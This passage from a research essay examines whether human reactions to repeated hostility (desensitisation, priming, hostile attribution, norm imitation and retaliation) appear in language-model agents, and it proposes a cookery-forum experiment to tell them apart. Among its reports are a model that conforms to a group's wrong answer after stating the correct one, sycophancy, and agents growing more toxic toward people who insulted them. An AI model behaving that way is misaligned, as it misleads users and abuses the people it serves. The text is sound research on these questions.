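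A model can therefore represent arousal without having a body, but neither study tested whether its reaction weakens with repetition.

### Priming and hostile attribution

Priming has the best support, at least for grammar. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT and Vicuna, an early open model, tended to reuse the structure of the sentence they had just completed, and did so more when the verb was the same, and people do both. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked inside models for traces of earlier conversation. When a model switched between a behaviour such as sycophancy and its opposite, its internal activity usually moved less than the normal distance between the two, so the internal change was incomplete.

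Neither study used insults. In the large replications of hostile priming, hostile phrases barely changed people's judgements. If twenty hostile posts made an agent much more suspicious of strangers, the agent would be reacting far more strongly than those participants did, though real insults might have affected them more.

People and language models differ more clearly in hostile attribution. One experiment in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) describes an insurance employee, Stephan, who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either keeps quiet or reports them. Depending on what Stephan did, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people suggested that he wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues. At most 1% of answers from Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, suggested this. Four recent Claude models were also more charitable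 than people when they rated the motives of a doctor who reported a colleague's fraud.

When a sentence added to the story gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, between 55% and 93% of Gemma's answers named a hostile motive, compared with 7% or less when the added sentence was about moving an armchair. Gemma could therefore attribute malice easily, but rarely did so unless the text supplied a reason.

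Wu and Shi also tested whether Gemma represented more suspicion of the doctor internally than it expressed in its ratings. They trained simple detectors to read each motive from the model's internal activity, then compared these readings with the ratings. For hostile motives the two did not differ reliably, so the suspicion was largely missing from the internal readings too. This is evidence against the idea that training only stops Gemma from expressing suspicion, although such detectors can miss information that the model stores in another form.

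Twenty insults might act as the missing reason, and an agent could then interpret the next unclear remark as an attack. However, the grudge was Stephan's, and Gemma used it to explain Stephan's own behaviour. To resemble the human bias, an agent would have to go further and interpret a stranger's remark as hostile because *other* people had been rude.

### Scripts, norms and retaliation

People learn aggressive scripts by seeing and rehearsing them. A language model has already read many arguments before deployment, so hostile posts may bring out a script it already learned. They can teach it a new one only through further training or through instructions that the agent saves and reuses. The experiments with 4chan posts support the possibility of learning through further training, since adding toxic text to the training data made models write more toxic text. However, those models learned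 by adjusting their weights to predict the text, which has little in common with a person trying out a behaviour and seeing how others react.

The Grok episode and simulated forums support norm imitation, but an experiment on conformity shows that a match with human behaviour can be misleading. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch had groups of actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and real participants went along with them on about 37% of trials. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated the test with three open models and five scripted companions. When the instructions presented the task as routine, the models almost never conformed. When the instructions named the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed on 83.3% of trials, and in some of these answers it stated the correct length before giving the wrong one. It conformed on 39.2% of trials when the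 task used invented symbols instead of lines. The two Llama models hardly conformed in any of these conditions.

The 39.2% is close to the human figure, but people in Asch's experiments did not know what the experiment was about, whereas in gpt-oss-120B the effect depended on the label. This does not rule out norm imitation in hostile discussions, because choosing a tone for a forum, unlike judging the length of a line, has no correct answer. Bose's results for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, suggest that this difference matters. Irrelevant numbers did not shift the model's answers about facts it had learned, but they almost completely determined its estimates of invented quantities.

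The nearest evidence on retaliation comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to defect, which means exploiting the other player. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had models play against 240 standard strategies. The models were "provocable", meaning they responded to defection, and they adapted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more cooperative than people. Against opponents that mostly defected, their play resembled the Grim Trigger strategy, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and never cooperates again. People in such games tend to defect from the start.

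These are old models, and withdrawing cooperation is often the sensible way to play. An agent loses nothing when it is insulted, so insulting back has no similar justification. The games do offer a useful measure, though. *SODE* (2026), a set of tests of social behaviour in agents, subtracts an agent's rate of cooperation with exploitative partners from its rate with generous ones. The equivalent for toxicity would be how much more toxic an agent's replies are to someone who has insulted it than to someone who has not.

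### The case for transfer

The strongest argument that human patterns carry over is that language models learn to predict what people write, which depends on how others have treated them. In the novels, forums and chat logs used for training, someone who has endured a page of insults writes differently from someone who has not. A model that captures this regularity can reproduce the effect of insults without a body or feelings, just as a novelist can write a convincing angry letter while calm.

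Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the assistant character also draws on this knowledge of people, and add causal evidence. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and scored its preferences with the Elo system used to rank chess players. Strengthening the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's score by 303 points on average. A chess player rated 303 points below an opponent should win only about 15% of the time. The representation therefore affects the model's choices as well as its descriptions of emotion.

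Models also reproduce the results of many published experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of main effects (the overall effects of single factors). *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) tested 133 findings from research on media effects, which includes much of the work on violent films and games, and found that findings with larger effects in humans were more likely to replicate.

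If this argument is right, models should be best at reproducing the behaviour that people put into writing. Text records retaliation, sarcasm and the customs of a forum in great detail. A reader who has stopped minding insults usually writes nothing about it. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect an agent to imitate and retaliate than to become desensitised.

### The case against transfer

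Similar curves in humans and agents can have different causes. The cumulative curve from Chirper.ai could rise even if exposure had no effect, and a real rise in per-reply risk could come from the agent copying words from its context rather than from desensitisation.

Language models' record of replicating human results is also weakest for the kinds of effect that matter most here. GPT-4's success rate fell to between 46% and 63% for interaction effects, where the influence of one factor depends on another. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) puts the figure at 27% for research on media effects. Many findings in desensitisation research are interactions. For example, a violent game reduced the brain response of inexperienced players but not of experienced ones. Most effects of violent media are also small, and small effects were less likely to replicate.

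Success also varies between models. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments about business decisions. The smallest version of Qwen 2.5 failed six of the nine, while the largest passed seven. People differ as well, but a human mechanism that appears in only some versions of a model is a poor basis for predicting how agents in general will behave.

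Models may also respond more to the wording of an experiment than to its meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) used small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of test items. People's and models' answers diverged on the reworded items, even for CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments. A model trained on descriptions of a famous result can reproduce it in the familiar version of the task and fail to do so in a new one.

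Even the emotion vectors are open to a philosophical objection. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model can inherit the relations among fear, anger and shame from human writing without having emotions of its own. Steering does not settle whether the model has emotions, because concepts used to predict text will affect the text anyway. Better evidence would be a structure that tracks the system's own history and is not fully explained by the emotion concepts in its training text. Sofroniew and colleagues partly agree. They find the human-like arrangement of their vectors unsurprising and think a much simpler language model might have it too.

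This objection is strong against the claim that an agent *feels* less after many insults, but weaker against a claim about behaviour, because an agent that becomes abusive by predicting what an abused person would write is still abusive. The mechanism matters because it determines what would make the agent stop, and the explanations differ on what that would be.

### Predictions that differ

People's reactions can recover over hours or days, but an agent whose context and weights stay the same does not become less likely to write an insult just because time passes.

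A reset, meaning a new conversation with nothing carried over, should erase priming at once. It should also erase numbness, imitation and retaliation if they depend on the context. A reset can therefore show whether an effect depends on the context, but not which of these mechanisms produced it.

Adding neutral text is more informative because it should weaken priming mainly when it comes after the insults, while its position should not matter if the agent is estimating how hostile the forum is.

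Temkit seems to have evidence against dilution, but the balanced judgements it used to dilute the negative ones may have caused the whole effect. Two small models judged computer code after 50 earlier judgements, five from a mostly negative set and 45 from a balanced one. Their answers shifted by 36 to 39 percentage points wherever the five were placed, about as much as after 50 mostly negative judgements. Balanced judgements alone shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points, while 50 trivia questions shifted them by only 5 and 18. The neutral text in a test of toxicity should therefore be ordinary posts that the agent doesn't have to judge.

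Toxicity ratings distinguish desensitisation from priming and norm imitation, because only desensitisation should make an agent rate insults as less toxic. A primed agent should rate new insults at least as harshly as before. An agent imitating a norm may rate insults as acceptable on the forum but still highly toxic.

### One experiment

Suppose an agent takes part in a cookery forum. Before each test it reads 32 short messages addressed to it, of which 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 are toxic. The toxic messages are all about equally severe, unlike those in the abuse experiment by Guey and colleagues. They always come last, so the final message is toxic at every dose above zero. The others are neutral, of the same length and on the same topics. The agent doesn't answer any of the messages, so its own replies don't build up in the context.

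Each test uses a fresh copy of the context, so that one answer cannot affect the next. There are three probes:

- **A mild provocation.** Somebody writes "Did you even read the recipe?" and the agent replies. In one version the writer is an account that sent some of the earlier messages, in another a newcomer to the forum, and in a third a stranger on a gardening site. The researchers score the toxicity of the reply.
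- **An ambiguous remark.** A newcomer writes "Well, that's one way to make a loaf." The agent completes a sentence about why the person wrote this, as in the experiment by Wu and Shi, and a coder who doesn't know the dose records whether the motive is hostile.
- **Toxicity ratings.** The agent rates new texts from 0 to 100. Some are as insulting as the toxic messages it has read, and others are blunt but fair criticism.

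The wording should be new and not mention psychology, since Bose found that naming an experiment can create the effect. Psychologists already have a questionnaire for the second probe, the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, and *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) uses language models to score people's answers. The questionnaire's scenarios may be in the models' training data, so researchers would do better to write new ones in the same style.

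Two more arms repeat every dose. In the reset arm, the software opens a new conversation after the 32 messages and gives the probe there, once with persistent memory off and once with it on. In the dilution arm, the agent also reads 32 neutral messages from the same forum, either before or after the original set. Both versions contain the same text, so only the order can explain a difference between them.

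The effect of a dose is a simple subtraction:

effect(*d*) = average score after *d* toxic messages − average score after none

Both averages come from contexts of the same length, so length cannot explain the difference. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* similarly compares hostile and neutral versions of the same discussion. The table shows what each explanation predicts as the dose rises.

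| Explanation | Reply to the mild provocation | Ambiguous remark | Ratings of new insults | Extra neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbness | Fewer objections; more toxic only if restraint also weakens | No more hostile, perhaps less | Milder | No firm prediction |
| Priming | More toxic to everyone | More hostile | The same or harsher | Weakens the effect mainly when it comes last |
| Norm imitation | More toxic on the cookery forum, not on the gardening site | Little change | The same | Weakens the effect in either position |
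| Retaliation | More toxic only to accounts that sent insults | Little change, since the writer is new | The same | Little change |
| Reaction to the current message only | The same at every dose | The same | The same | No effect to weaken |

The shape of the curve gives some evidence about which mechanism is at work. Retaliation could appear in full after a single insult from the account in question, as in Grim Trigger. An agent estimating how hostile the forum is should change quickly over the first few toxic messages and then level off. Gradual numbness should keep growing between 8 and 32 toxic messages. These differences are matters of degree, so the curves alone would not identify the mechanism.

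Suppose toxic replies rise from 5% with no toxic messages to 12% with eight, and the increase is the same for the insulting accounts, the newcomer and the stranger on the gardening site. Suppose also that hostile interpretations of the remark about the loaf rise, while ratings of new insults do not change. If the effect nearly disappears when neutral messages come after the toxic ones, but not when they come before, priming explains all of these results. If ratings of new insults also fell, priming alone would not explain the results. A mixed result would not be surprising, since the men in *Hostile and Hardened?* also showed signs of both heightened alertness and dulling.

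If an agent rated insults as milder after reading many of them, it might just be using the scale differently, in which case its ratings of blunt criticism should fall too. If only its ratings of insults fell, desensitisation would be the better explanation.

The experiment is cheap, because detecting a rise in toxic replies from 5% to 10% with 80% power takes about 430 replies at each dose, or roughly 3,000 for all seven. The researchers would need many different sets of messages, because 430 replies to one set would mostly show how the agent reacts to that set. Answers to a provocation usually contain "you", which could trigger the labelling bias that Yue found, so people should score a sample of the replies. Refusals and silence need their own category, because an agent that stops replying would otherwise look less toxic.

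None of this would show that a human mechanism had carried over unless people did the same tasks. They could read the messages in a few minutes, though an ethics committee might not let researchers show them 32 insults. The effects in people may also be too small to detect without thousands of participants. Participants could answer the same probes again the next day to test for recovery, which a model cannot show if its context is unchanged.
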